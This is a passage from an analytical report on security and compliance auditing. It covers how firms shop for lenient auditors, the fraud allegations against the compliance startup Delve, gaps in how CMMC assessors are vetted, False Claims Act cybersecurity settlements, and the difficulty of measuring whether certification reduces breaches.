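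Evidence from Gujarat offers some support even for this. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) compared 17 auditors working under the old system. Fifteen understated pollution on average, seven of them by a statistically significant amount, but a few were about right. Compared with an auditor at the 25th percentile of accuracy, one at the 75th was associated with a 12 percent higher audit fee and 22 percent fewer costly penalties for the plant. The economists suggest that cleaner plants hired accurate auditors to show the regulator that they had nothing to hide.

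With only 17 auditors, these estimates are imprecise, and the difference in fees could be due to chance. The accurate auditors also seemed to earn more from consulting, so a ban on consulting might have removed part of their reward for honesty. Even if reputation did keep a few good auditors in business, auditors across the market still reported 29 percent of readings falsely. The regulator's head said the agency knew which auditors were good, but plants could still satisfy the law with a report from a bad one.

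Reputation should do more to keep auditors honest when a few large firms dominate, because each has more to lose from a scandal. Duflo and colleagues accept this but point out that US financial markets had highly concentrated auditing and rating industries and still suffered serious failures. Liability also has limits. Gujarat's auditors already risked losing their certification for a false report, but before the experiment hardly anybody checked their readings.

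Client payment is therefore most defensible where mistakes come to light and readers can refuse a report from an auditor they distrust. Financial audits meet these conditions better than most, because running out of cash exposes a company's false profits and investors can sue. This may be one reason assigning auditors brought no clear gain in some of the Korean studies. A security auditor's mistakes can stay hidden much longer, and any breach may come through a system the audit didn't cover.

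## Choosing a lenient auditor

A firm that picks its own auditor can shop for a favorable report in several ways. It can dismiss an auditor who has found a serious problem and hire another. Before hiring anyone, it can ask several auditors how they would treat a known weakness and choose the one with the most lenient answer. Or it can hire an auditor known for passing everyone. Outsiders can sometimes see a dismissal, but the other methods leave little evidence.

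Firms also change auditors for innocent reasons, such as a lower fee, a merger or poor service. Some firms that want a lenient auditor never change, because they already have one. The number of changes therefore doesn't reliably show how common shopping is.

### What another attempt is worth

Suppose a firm's security is deficient, and any one auditor has a 10 percent chance of wrongly passing it. If the firm can try five auditors and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes it is 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵). A firm with good security gains much less from extra attempts, since it would probably have passed the first audit.

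The table shows how this affects a buyer who sees only that a firm passed, assuming that half of all firms have good security and that an auditor passes those firms 95 percent of the time.

| Auditors a firm may try | Chance that a deficient firm gets a pass | Chance that a firm with a pass is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 19% | 84% |
| 3 | 27% | 79% |
| 5 | 41% | 71% |

No auditor in this example is careless or corrupt. The pass loses value because the buyer doesn't know how many failures came before it.

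If the deficient firm tried one auditor after another, it would pay for about four audits on average, or roughly $480,000 at the top of the Defense Department's estimate for CMMC. It would save money by learning in advance which auditor is most likely to pass it. Suppose four auditors would each pass the firm 2 percent of the time and the fifth would pass it 42 percent. The average is still 10 percent, but a firm that knows which auditor is lenient gets a 42 percent chance for a single fee.

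Real auditors' mistakes are not independent. Auditors who use the same checklist and screenshots will tend to miss the same gaps. If their mistakes coincided completely, all five would pass the firm or none would, and its chance of passing would stay at 10 percent. A new auditor may also look harder after learning why the last one left. But a failed audit helps the firm pass the next one by showing it which records to tidy up. It may also lead the firm to fix the problem, in which case the later pass is deserved. And if auditors know that clients can leave, they may all become more lenient.

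### What happens when auditors compete

Vehicle emissions tests show this last effect on a large scale. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel analyzed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York, where drivers choose a private garage. Garages with more competitors passed cars at higher rates. They were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient. The researchers argue that this pressure is greater when rules restrict price competition, because a garage that cannot lower its price can still offer an easier test.

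An inspector can help a customer's car pass in several ways. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts* describes inspectors who retest a borderline car until it passes, which amounts to audit shopping within a single garage. Others commit outright fraud by testing a cleaner car in its place.

Company audits leave more room for honest disagreement. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, auditors of many US public companies must give an opinion on internal controls, the procedures meant to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. If the auditor finds a "material weakness" that the company has not fixed by year-end, the opinion must be adverse. A "significant deficiency" is less serious, and the auditor can report it privately to management and the board's audit committee. Distinguishing the two takes judgment, so a company with a borderline problem has reason to look for an auditor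 who will call it a significant deficiency.

Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*, looked for signs that companies chose lenient auditors. Their sample covered 11,361 company-years from 2005 to 2011 in which the company began the year with a Big Four auditor. Companies dismissed their auditor in 322 of them. For each company-year, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the risk of an adverse opinion if the company dismissed its auditor and if it kept it. Companies tended to make the choice with the lower estimated risk. This method can detect a company that keeps a lenient auditor, which a simple count of dismissals would miss.

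On the study's main measure, the pattern appeared only in cities with more competition between auditors. On an alternative measure, there was some shopping in cities with less competition too. An auditor usually decides on the opinion late in the year, so a company that wants to avoid a bad one has more reason to dismiss its auditor then. The 85 dismissals in the second half of the year consistently fitted the shopping pattern, while the evidence for the 237 earlier ones was mixed. Of the companies that switched late, 54 percent moved to an auditor outside the Big Four, compared with 33 percent of those that switched early.

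The study's main weakness is that nobody re-examined the controls, so it shows which opinions companies were likely to get but not whether those opinions were correct. A company that hired a new auditor while repairing its controls could look as if it were shopping for a favorable opinion. Newton and colleagues cite earlier research in which companies with adverse opinions tended to replace their auditors with better ones. But they also found the shopping pattern in 1,124 company-years in which the accounts contained errors and the company had disclosed no material weakness, which makes an innocent explanation less likely in those cases.

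Auditors must also warn readers when they seriously doubt that a company will survive, and the evidence conflicts on whether companies shop for auditors to avoid this warning. Newton and colleagues found no sign of this after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. According to Compliance Week's *SOX did not end audit opinion shopping, study says*, research on more than 11,000 distressed companies from 2004 to 2012 found that companies could avoid the warning by shopping for an auditor. Newton and colleagues studied mostly large, healthy companies, which had less need to avoid a warning.

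### More complicated products, more shopping

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. Moody's and S&P long dominated the industry, and politicians often called for more competition. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used the growth of a third agency, Fitch, to test the effect of more competition. As Fitch grew, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. Their ratings also predicted default less well and matched the interest rates investors demanded less closely.

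This is a correlation, and Becker and Milbourn offer several possible explanations for it. But the decline was in the older agencies' ratings, so borrowers moving to a more lenient newcomer can't be the whole explanation. Investors may not have objected much. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a passage saying that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", because borrowers want high ratings and investors who already own the debt don't want downgrades.

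Shopping for ratings can inflate them even when every agency is honest. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models a market in which each agency makes an unbiased estimate of a product's quality, and the seller sees several estimates but publishes only the best. Estimates of a simple product are close together, so the seller gains little by choosing among them, but estimates of a complex product vary more, and the best one can be far too high.

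Suppose a product deserves a score of 70, and three assessors score it with errors that follow a bell curve and average zero. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of the three scores will average about 72. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the highest score will average about 78. Adding two more assessors of the same quality raises that average to about 82, which is why more competition makes the problem worse in Skreta and Veldkamp's model.

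Skreta and Veldkamp built the model to explain why ratings became inflated in the years before the financial crisis, even though borrowers had been paying for them since the 1970s. They argue that newer securities were more complex, so the agencies disagreed more. They quote Tom McGuire, a former chief of Moody's, who said that a bank unhappy with its rating could "tweak the numbers or try its luck with a competitor".

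Security audits fit this description better than emissions tests do. Two competent assessors can disagree about whether a company reviews its logs often enough, or whether a forgotten server is part of the system under examination. A more precise standard would reduce the disagreement and give companies less reason to shop for a lenient auditor. It would have a drawback if the most precise requirements were also the least important, such as the exact number of days between reviews.

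### What a SOC 2 report covers

SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) is an audit of a supplier's controls over its customers' data. Business customers commonly demand it from software companies, and typical subjects include cloud providers and payroll processors (Journal of Accountancy, 2026). The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the standards, and most states allow only licensed accounting firms to do the work, according to Grant Thornton's *What businesses need to know about SOC 2 developments*.

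A SOC 2 Type I report covers the design of a company's controls on a given date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often several months. The company describes its own system, lists its controls and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The auditor must choose the tests, carry them out, record the results and write the opinion. An AICPA official stressed in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026) that a SOC 2 report is not a certification. It can contain exceptions and qualifications, so a buyer has to read it to learn more than that an audit took place.

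Many companies now prepare for the audit with software that collects evidence, supplies template policies and tracks unfinished tasks. The vendor may also introduce the customer to an auditor. This saves time but gives the vendor influence over the auditor who is supposed to judge the vendor's work. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) warned auditors about deals that let a vendor limit an audit's scope, timing or access to evidence. Grant Thornton reports that the AICPA has also noticed vendor websites listing auditors that do not appear to be licensed.

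### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a startup founded in 2023, sold compliance software that promised to prepare companies for SOC 2 and similar audits in days. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), it reached a valuation of $300 million and was backed by the startup investor Y Combinator. In *Delve* (March 2026), a former client using the pseudonym DeepDelver accused the company of faking audits, alleging that it wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that audit firms signed them without real checks.

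The accusation relies on a spreadsheet that became public by mistake in December 2025 and linked to hundreds of clients' draft reports. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among them and found that 493 shared a particular sentence about security software. The count alone shows only that these reports shared some template text, not that they were near-identical, as some later accounts describe them. Shared text would not be surprising in the part of a report that describes a company's ordinary security tools.

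The auditors' conclusions are stronger evidence. The leak included 259 Type II reports, and DeepDelver found the same test procedures and results in all of them. In every report, the auditor stated that it could not test how the client deleted departing customers' data because no customer had left during the audit period. If each client had a 95 percent chance of losing no customers in that time, the chance that all 259 lost none would be about two in a million. Every report also stated that no key staff or roles had changed, and that the auditor could not test a control requiring cyberattack insurance because there had been no attacks, although an auditor can check insurance by reading the policy.

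DeepDelver also found drafts that already contained test results and a favorable opinion, even though the client had not yet supplied a signature, a description of the company or a diagram of its network. If auditors signed this text unchanged, they gave an opinion on systems they had not examined. The drafts would be sloppy but not fraudulent if the auditors replaced the text after doing their own tests. Comparing the drafts with the final reports and the auditors' working papers would show which happened.

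Delve denies the allegations. After the leak, its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told clients their reports were valid, and in April he called the posts a mix of "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context". Inc.'s *The Delve scandal* reports that Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Kaushik also admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. Delve dropped some audit firms it considered substandard and offered clients free repeat audits, according to a summary of TechCrunch's reporting by UDLAP, a Mexican university. These steps suggest that some audits were poor, but they do not prove that Delve fabricated them.

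A firm can end up with a lenient auditor without looking for one, because the fastest and cheapest offer is likely to involve the least checking. By its own account, DeepDelver's employer chose Delve for its speed, price and famous customers. The price fell from $15,000 to $6,000 during the sales talks. Once it had signed up, the company worried that such an easy process would not get it through an audit, but it went ahead when Delve replied that it had never failed one. It adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate because rewriting them would have taken too long, and later kept quiet when the software gave the company's customers false answers about its security.

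Some of the client's customers never opened the audit report, and it did not protect them. Others had to do much of the checking themselves. They asked for the results of a simulated attack that had never taken place, and the client lost several deals while it tried to answer them.

Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, and several well-known clients moved to competitors. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a commentary hostile to the company, mentions a class action. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that companies relying on flawed reports may face legal trouble themselves.

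In February, a month before DeepDelver's post, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026) described accountants' fears that vendors' promises of quick, cheap reports would discredit SOC audits. In April the AICPA published ethics guidance on deals with software vendors. In May it told the accountants who review other firms' work to look for identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). Reviewers who see warning signs should often compare about five audits, because a copied report can look normal on its own. The guidance does not name Delve.

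### Ways to limit shopping

One remedy is to make firms disclose failed and abandoned audits. In the earlier example, a firm that fails one audit and then passes another has only a 35 percent chance of being good, assuming it changed nothing in between. A buyer who saw both results would know to ask questions. But disclosure could hurt a firm that hired a strict auditor, failed and then fixed every problem. The record should therefore include what the auditor found and whether anyone later confirmed the repair.

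Firms would also try to keep failures off the record. They could end an audit before the auditor wrote anything down, or call the first attempt a practice assessment. To prevent this, the rules could require firms to register each audit before it begins, as medical researchers register trials. Even then, a firm could ask auditors informally how they would treat a problem. In the late 1980s, US securities regulators tightened the disclosure rules for companies that change auditors, specifically to address shopping. The tighter rules may have reduced it, but Newton and colleagues still found signs of it two decades later.

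A public register of reports would help outsiders notice patterns. DeepDelver could compare hundreds of SOC 2 reports only because somebody leaked them, since companies normally share them in confidence. A register could omit network diagrams and other sensitive details but include the auditor's name, the systems examined, the tests and the results. Plante Moran's *Why a high quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) points out that the public can look up the date and status of an accounting firm's last peer review. However, a buyer can learn little from this about a particular report.

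A register would also help firms find a lenient auditor. If it showed that one auditor passes 99 percent of its clients and another 80 percent, a firm with problems to hide would know to hire the first. The register would therefore need to include the results of back-checks, and buyers would have to refuse reports from inaccurate auditors.

Assigning each firm a single auditor prevents it from choosing its auditor or trying several. In the example, the deficient firm's chance of a pass falls from 41 percent to 10 percent. In Gujarat, random assignment was part of the package that sharply reduced false reports. Assignment is also practical for routine work. Pierce and Snyder surveyed state websites and found that 27 US states licensed multiple private firms to inspect vehicles, while 11 ran the test stations themselves and one licensed a private monopoly.

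Assigned auditors would wrongly fail some good firms, one in 20 in the example, and those firms would need a way to appeal. Giving every failed firm a new audit would bring back part of the problem, since a deficient firm with two independent chances passes 19 percent of the time. A better appeal would give the second auditor the first one's findings and require a written answer to each. Someone would also have to supervise the fees, which South Korean companies with assigned auditors complained about.

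Limits on switching are easier to introduce but can make lenient audits more likely. A rule that keeps firms with the same auditor for several years stops them from leaving a strict one, but it also lets them stay with a lenient one. Mandatory rotation makes firms leave lenient auditors, but it makes them leave strict ones too. The US audit regulator considered mandatory rotation in 2011 and dropped the idea in 2013 after strong resistance from companies and politicians. A former head of Deloitte had objected that companies could use it to disguise a voluntary change of auditor as a required one.

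The results on timing support a narrower rule. A firm could change auditors freely between audits but not after an audit had begun, unless the auditor resigned or a supervisor agreed. The firm would then have to commit to an auditor before knowing what the auditor would find. This would prevent last-minute dismissals while leaving firms mostly free to switch for a better price, but it would not stop a firm from choosing a lenient auditor from the start.

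Such rules would also have to cover software vendors that choose auditors for their customers. DeepDelver estimates that more than 99 percent of Delve's clients went to two audit firms over six months. An auditor in that position depends much more on the vendor than on any one client, so limiting each client's freedom to switch auditors would leave the main pressure in place. Plante Moran suggests that buyers ask whether an auditor has a relationship with a tool provider. If auditors had to state in each report who referred the client and how much of their income comes from that source, buyers would not have to ask.

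## Checking the auditors and penalizing false statements

In defense contracting, the US government vets assessor firms before allowing them to examine contractors, and it sues contractors that misstate their security, but both controls have gaps.

### How CMMC vetted its assessors

An assessor firm must meet 12 requirements before it can examine contractors. The Cyber AB, the program's accreditation body, checks ten of them, including insurance, foreign ownership, a signed agreement and code of conduct, and qualified staff. The Defense Department checks the other two. It runs its own background check and tests the firm's network against NIST SP 800-171.

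For DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025), the department's Inspector General examined the files of 11 of the 48 firms that The Cyber AB had authorized by September 2023. The 11 were not a statistical sample, so the results are not error rates for all 48. The Inspector General was satisfied with ten of the 12 requirements and found these problems with the other two:

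| What The Cyber AB had to confirm | Result for the 11 firms |
|---|---|
| Signed agreement and code of conduct | Missing for 2 |
| The quality control lead holds a certification | Not verified for 4 |
| The firm employs or contracts with a certified assessor | Not adequately verified for 7 |
| The firm employs or contracts with a certified quality control lead | Not adequately verified for 10 |

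The Cyber AB had accepted a company email address as proof that someone worked for the firm. But a firm may leave a former employee's account open, and an address doesn't show what its owner's job is. The Cyber AB's chief executive said the missing agreements might have been lost in a 2022 change of computer systems. The chief executive also said The Cyber AB had not strictly enforced the certification rule for quality control leads because it did not think they needed technical skills. The department had explained that rule only orally.

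These are mostly record-keeping failures, and a firm with a missing form could still do excellent assessments. The Inspector General's staff learned more by watching government assessors test the networks of three firms that wanted to become assessors. The staff disagreed with two of about 330 decisions, but thought two of the three firms should have failed as a result, because a firm must meet every requirement to pass. Both decisions concerned a rule on disabling inactive accounts. One firm, which had only two employees, had not set a time limit for inactivity. The other had no rule for accounts shared by several people. The government's assessment center later conceded the first case but disputed the second, saying the firm's cloud system did not allow shared accounts.

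The Inspector General blamed the lapses on the department, which had no process for checking The Cyber AB's authorizations. CMMC officials said they did not review the authorization records for accuracy and completeness. They planned to rely on an international standard for accreditation bodies, which involves peer review, but The Cyber AB did not have to meet that standard until December 2026 at the earliest.

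The report made ten recommendations, including a quality check on the whole process, a review of employment records, and a full re-examination of each assessor firm every three years, not just another test of its network. The department partially agreed with them. It replied to the recommendation on employment records that it could not require assessor firms to hire permanent staff, but the Inspector General had asked only that The Cyber AB confirm who worked there. When the report came out in January 2025, the Inspector General had closed one recommendation, accepted the department's plans for four and considered five unresolved. An undated list from the Inspector General's office shows eight still open.

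The audit did not test whether assessors judge contractors correctly, which would require re-examining a sample of certified contractors. Assessors had issued about 2,000 certificates by August 2026, so a 5 percent sample would take about 100 visits, slightly fewer than the government's assessment center planned for 2020. That would give a rough estimate of how often certificates are wrong, but it would not identify bad assessors, because it would check only about one certificate from each of the roughly 110 assessor firms.

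### Peer review and public inspection

Accounting has two established ways of checking auditors' work. In peer review, which covers SOC 2 audits, accountants from one firm examine a sample of another firm's work. For audits of listed companies, Congress gave the job to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and those with fewer every three years. It can also penalize firms and individual auditors.

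Peer reviewers know the work well, and the government doesn't have to employ them. But a reviewer who expects to be reviewed in turn has a reason to be lenient, and if the audit firm under review chooses and pays the reviewer, the reviewer has the same conflict of interest as an auditor paid by its client. A public inspector doesn't depend on the firm for fees, though the government has to find and pay people with the right skills.

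Either kind of check works less well if auditors can predict it. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* studied audit firms' inspections of their own teams. Teams could often predict which audits the firm would inspect, and they worked harder on those. Their effort fell back to its earlier level after a good rating. If the rating was bad, they worked harder on that client's later audits, and the client's accounts improved if the PCAOB had not found the firm's inspection program deficient. In Gujarat, by contrast, the back-checks were random and unannounced.

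The evidence on public inspection is better. Adverse opinions on listed companies' internal controls became rarer between 2005 and 2009, and regulators suspected that auditors were missing material weaknesses. From 2010, the PCAOB told its inspectors to focus on audits of these controls.

DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, examined the opinions auditors gave after inspections, for fiscal years 2010 to 2013. They calculated the share of each audit firm's inspected audits in which inspectors found deficient work on internal controls. They then tested whether a firm gave more adverse opinions after a worse inspection report, allowing for permanent differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in a given year.

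An audit firm with a deficiency rate at the 90th percentile had a predicted 5.2 percent chance of giving a client an adverse opinion, compared with 2.0 percent at the 10th percentile, a difference of 32 adverse opinions per 1,000 clients. These figures come from a 2015 draft, and the version that DeFond and Lennox published in 2017 reports the same pattern.

After a critical inspection, companies whose accounts contained material errors were also more likely to get an adverse opinion, which suggests that auditors were finding real problems rather than just becoming harsher to please the inspectors. Fees rose too, as they would if auditors were doing more work, although the increase was statistically significant only for the larger audit firms that the PCAOB inspects every year. The inspectors criticized poor testing and evaluation, not lenient opinions, so a firm could not satisfy them just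 by giving more adverse opinions.

Every US firm that audits listed companies is subject to inspection, so the study had no uninspected group for comparison. It therefore estimates the effect of a critical report, not of inspections as a whole. An audit firm that took on riskier clients might also have received worse inspections and had more reasons to give adverse opinions. The study measured what auditors reported, not whether companies repaired their controls.

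DeFond and Lennox cite earlier research in which unfavorable inspections did not significantly reduce US auditors' market share, and auditors said their clients took little interest in the details. Unfavorable inspections did hurt auditors' pay and promotion prospects. The pressure to improve therefore seems to have come more from the regulator and the auditors' employers than from clients.

### How the False Claims Act works

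Inspection can improve audits, but many defense contractors still score themselves. The main legal threat to those who report false scores is the False Claims Act, a Civil War-era law against defrauding the government. In 2021 the Justice Department announced an initiative to use it in cybersecurity cases.

The government can sue, or a private person, usually a current or former employee, can sue on its behalf. According to Whistleblower Law Collaborative, a law firm that represented the whistleblower in the MORSECORP case, the private person files a sealed complaint and receives 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered if the case succeeds. The government investigates and decides whether to take over the case.

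The plaintiff must prove that the contractor knowingly submitted a false claim for payment or caused someone else to. Nixon Peabody's *Honeywell settlement shows FCA risk for NIST 800-171 gaps* (2026) explains that a contractor may be making a false claim if it sends an ordinary invoice while knowingly out of compliance. "Knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, but not honest mistakes. A firm therefore can't protect itself by refusing to check whether it complies.

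The falsehood must also be material, meaning it could have influenced the government's decision to pay. A contractor may have a defense, because the Defense Department long treated firms with unmet requirements as compliant if they had a plan to close the gaps. The government can answer that a false score hid how large the gaps were.

A contractor found liable owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The loss is hard to calculate if the product worked and nobody stole any data. Most firms settle, usually for less than triple the loss. For example, the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) with Honeywell Aerospace set the total payment at 2.1 times the restitution.

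### MORSECORP's score

MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, worked for the Army and the Air Force. The Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* lists facts that the company admitted, and law firms' accounts add some exact dates.

- **January 2018:** By this date, the company's contracts required all the NIST controls. It did not have them all in place until at least February 2023. For the first three years it also lacked a complete written security plan.
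- **January 21, 2021:** It reported a score of 104 out of 110.
- **July 27, 2022:** An outside consultant told it that the real score was minus 142. According to Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP Over Cybersecurity Program*, the company had only 22 percent of the controls in place.
- **January 2023:** Its head of security, Kevin Berich, filed a whistleblower suit, as Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* recounts.
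- **March 2023:** The government served a subpoena about its security.
- **June 2023:** It corrected its score.
- **March 2025:** It agreed to pay $4.6 million, of which the whistleblower received $851,000.

The two scores are 246 points apart on a 313-point scale. The consultant assessed the company 18 months after the company scored itself, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the company lied in 2021. The evidence of knowledge is much stronger from July 2022, when the company learned the score was wrong but left it in the government's database for almost 11 months. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) calls this the first such settlement based on failing to update a score after an outside assessment.

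The consultant's report also created a record of what the company knew. Like Utah's rule on actual notice, this could discourage firms from hiring someone to look for problems. The law limits this effect by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but deliberate ignorance is harder to prove than knowledge documented in a report.

### Other recent settlements

The table covers settlements since March 2025, based on Justice Department announcements and other accounts. The other accounts include Starks's *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (2026), on ILC Dover, and AiSeek's *Johnson Controls agrees to pay $5 million to resolve federal cybersecurity allegations* (2026).

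| Company | Announced | Payment | Period of alleged violations | How the case began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP | March 2025 | $4.6 million | 2018–2023 | Head of security |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | May 2025 | $8.4 million | 2015–2021 | Former director of engineering |
| Aero Turbine and its owner | July 2025 | $1.75 million | Not listed | The companies reported themselves |
| LOGZONE | June 2026 | $507,144 | 2021–2025 | Government assessment |
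| Honeywell Aerospace | September 2026 | $2.04 million | 2020–2023 | Former employee |
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | November 2026 | $13 million | 2018–2024 | Former director of cybersecurity |
| Johnson Controls | November 2026 | $5 million | 2018–2025 | Former employee |

The Justice Department's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234* announced an eighth settlement in December 2025, with Swiss Automation, which makes metal parts for larger contractors. The government alleged that the company's poor protection of technical drawings caused false claims. The same theory could apply to an assessor who knowingly signs a false certificate, but so far the contractors and their owners have paid in all eight cases.

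The four settlements in 2026 total about $20.5 million, most of it from ILC Dover. Whistleblower Law Collaborative's *ILC Dover Agrees to Pay Record High $13 Million to Settle Cybersecurity* (2026) calls that payment a record, while Starks calls it only one of the bigger ones. ILC Dover's parent, Ingersoll Rand, said it discovered the problem after buying the company in June 2024 and had fixed it by October. If so, ILC Dover could have ended the violations within a few months, though they allegedly lasted six years.

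### Why detection depends on insiders

Five of the seven cases in the table began with a current or former employee. The people who best know a network's weaknesses are often the ones who run its security. A large contractor has many such people, but a machine shop that hires an outside company to run its computers may have nobody who knows both the real state of the network and the score the shop reported.

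The rewards are also much larger at big companies. ILC's former director of cybersecurity will receive $2.35 million, about 18 percent of the settlement. The same share of LOGZONE's payment would be about $92,000, which might not make up for a lost career.

The case of LOGZONE, a contractor that government assessors scored at minus 170, shows that inspections can take the place of reports from insiders. The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* credits the government's assessment and does not mention a whistleblower. National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026) dates that assessment to 2024, about three years after the alleged violations began.

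Settlements establish less than a trial would. MORSECORP admitted the main facts, but ILC's parent settled without admitting liability, and the Honeywell, LOGZONE and Johnson Controls settlements resolved only allegations. SecurityInfoWatch's *DOJ Doubles Down on Contractor Cyber Compliance Scrutiny* notes that the government doesn't have to prove a breach occurred, so it can punish a false statement before anyone exploits the weakness. For the same reason, the cases provide little evidence about whether firms with false scores suffer more breaches.

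Johnson Controls suffered a ransomware attack in September 2023, during the period the settlement covers. Dark Reading's *Johnson Controls Ransomware Cleanup Costs Top $27M & Counting* describes the expense. But the timing alone does not connect the attack to the alleged failures.

An outside certificate complicates these cases because a contractor can say it relied on an expert. Shaw (2026), in *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses In Cybersecurity Certification Vetting*, warns that relying on a poorly vetted assessor might itself count as reckless disregard. That seems unlikely if the contractor had no reason to doubt the assessor, since it cannot inspect The Cyber AB's files. The argument would be stronger against a firm that chose its assessor because that assessor was known to pass everyone.

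The act also protects only government money. If a startup shows a private customer a false SOC 2 report of the kind Delve allegedly produced, the customer has to rely on other laws.

### How much the lawsuits deter

The eight settlements came over about 20 months, or roughly five a year, and the average payment was about $4.5 million. About 29,500 firms a year receive defense contracts with the cybersecurity clause. Nobody knows how many of them knowingly violate it, so the table uses two assumptions.

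| | Half of firms knowingly violate the clause | A tenth do |
|---|---|---|
| Number of violators | 14,750 | 2,950 |
| A violator's chance of settling in a given year | 1 in 2,950 | 1 in 590 |
| Expected payment per violator per year | about $1,500 | about $7,600 |

If a firm saves $40,000 a year by neglecting its security, neither figure is high enough to deter it. If legal fees and lost contracts made being caught five times as expensive, the expected cost would be only about $7,600 under the first assumption, but about $38,000 under the second, close to what the firm saves.

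The estimate assumes that every violator faces the same risk and the same average payment. A large contractor with many knowledgeable employees faces far more risk than average, and a small one probably faces less. The estimate also assumes that these eight cases are all the relevant settlements and that the current pace will continue. Other counts are higher. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Settles Cybersecurity FCA Claims With PE Firm and Government Contractors* counted six cybersecurity settlements by the end of July 2025 alone, though the initiative also covers firms outside defense. More cases may be under seal, since Honeywell's took four years to settle. Doubling the number of settlements would double the expected payments, which would still be well below $40,000.

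Tripling the damages does little to deter false statements when so few violators are caught. If a firm gains as much as the government loses, a penalty of three times that amount deters it only if it expects more than a one-in-three chance of being caught. At Honeywell's multiple of 2.1, the chance would have to be nearly half.

More inspections would help more than larger multiples. Suppose the government's assessment center inspected 110 randomly chosen contractors a year, half of them were knowingly violating the clause, and every violator it found paid the average settlement. Settlements would rise from five a year to about 60, and a violator's expected payment would rise from about $1,500 to about $18,000. The government would also learn how many scores are false, which it cannot learn from cases that whistleblowers choose to bring.

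## What breach and insurance data show about security

A firm can score itself honestly, pass an honest audit and still be breached. There is little evidence on whether firms that conform to a framework suffer fewer breaches. The most quoted figures come from organizations that run or sell certification schemes, while independent studies of disclosure laws and investment have mostly found modest effects or none.

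### Why simple comparisons mislead

Comparing breach rates at certified and uncertified firms can mislead, because researchers can count only the breaches that somebody discovers and reports. Suppose certification cuts the yearly chance of a breach from 2 percent to 1 percent. If certified firms notice 80 percent of their breaches and other firms notice only 40 percent, both groups will report a rate of 0.8 percent, and certification will appear to have no effect.

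The opposite error arises when careful firms choose to get certified. Suppose certification does nothing, careful firms have a 1 percent chance of a breach each year, and careless firms have a 3 percent chance. If 80 percent of certified firms and 30 percent of uncertified firms are careful, their breach rates will be 1.4 percent and 2.4 percent, and certification will appear to prevent 42 percent of breaches. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2024), which interviews the same organizations repeatedly, found this kind of selection. The best-protected organizations were the most likely to adopt a security standard and the least likely to drop it.

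Firms also differ in how attractive they are to attackers. A later round of the UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) found that 74 percent of businesses with at least 500 employees reported an incident other than phishing in the past year, compared with 62 percent of medium-sized ones. Large firms are also much more likely to hold certificates, so a comparison that ignored size could make certification look harmful.

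An attack can also prompt a firm to improve its security. Organizations that had suffered a damaging incident by their first interview were more likely to have improved their basic controls by the second. They were also at higher risk, with 57 percent reporting another damaging incident at the second interview, compared with 16 percent of organizations that had reported no incident at the first. Such firms still carry this higher risk when they get certified.

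Comparing the same firm before and after certification doesn't solve this. In the survey, 43 percent of the organizations with a damaging incident at the first interview had none at the second. The total with a damaging incident fell only from 475 to 472, because nearly as many other organizations had one only at the second interview. A firm that buys a certificate after a bad year will often have a better year next, even if the certificate has no effect.

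Woods and Böhme, in *SoK*, a review of research on measuring cyber risk, warn that simple statistical relationships between security and harm can be spurious for reasons like these. Studies need to compare similar firms, and they need a lot of them, because serious breaches are rare. The number of organizations required in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

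where p₁ and p₂ are the two breach rates. The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent, and 0.84 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference.

| Fall in yearly breach risk | Organizations needed in each group |
|---|---|
| From 10 percent to 5 percent | about 430 |
| From 2 percent to 1 percent | about 2,300 |
| From 2 percent to 1.5 percent | about 10,800 |

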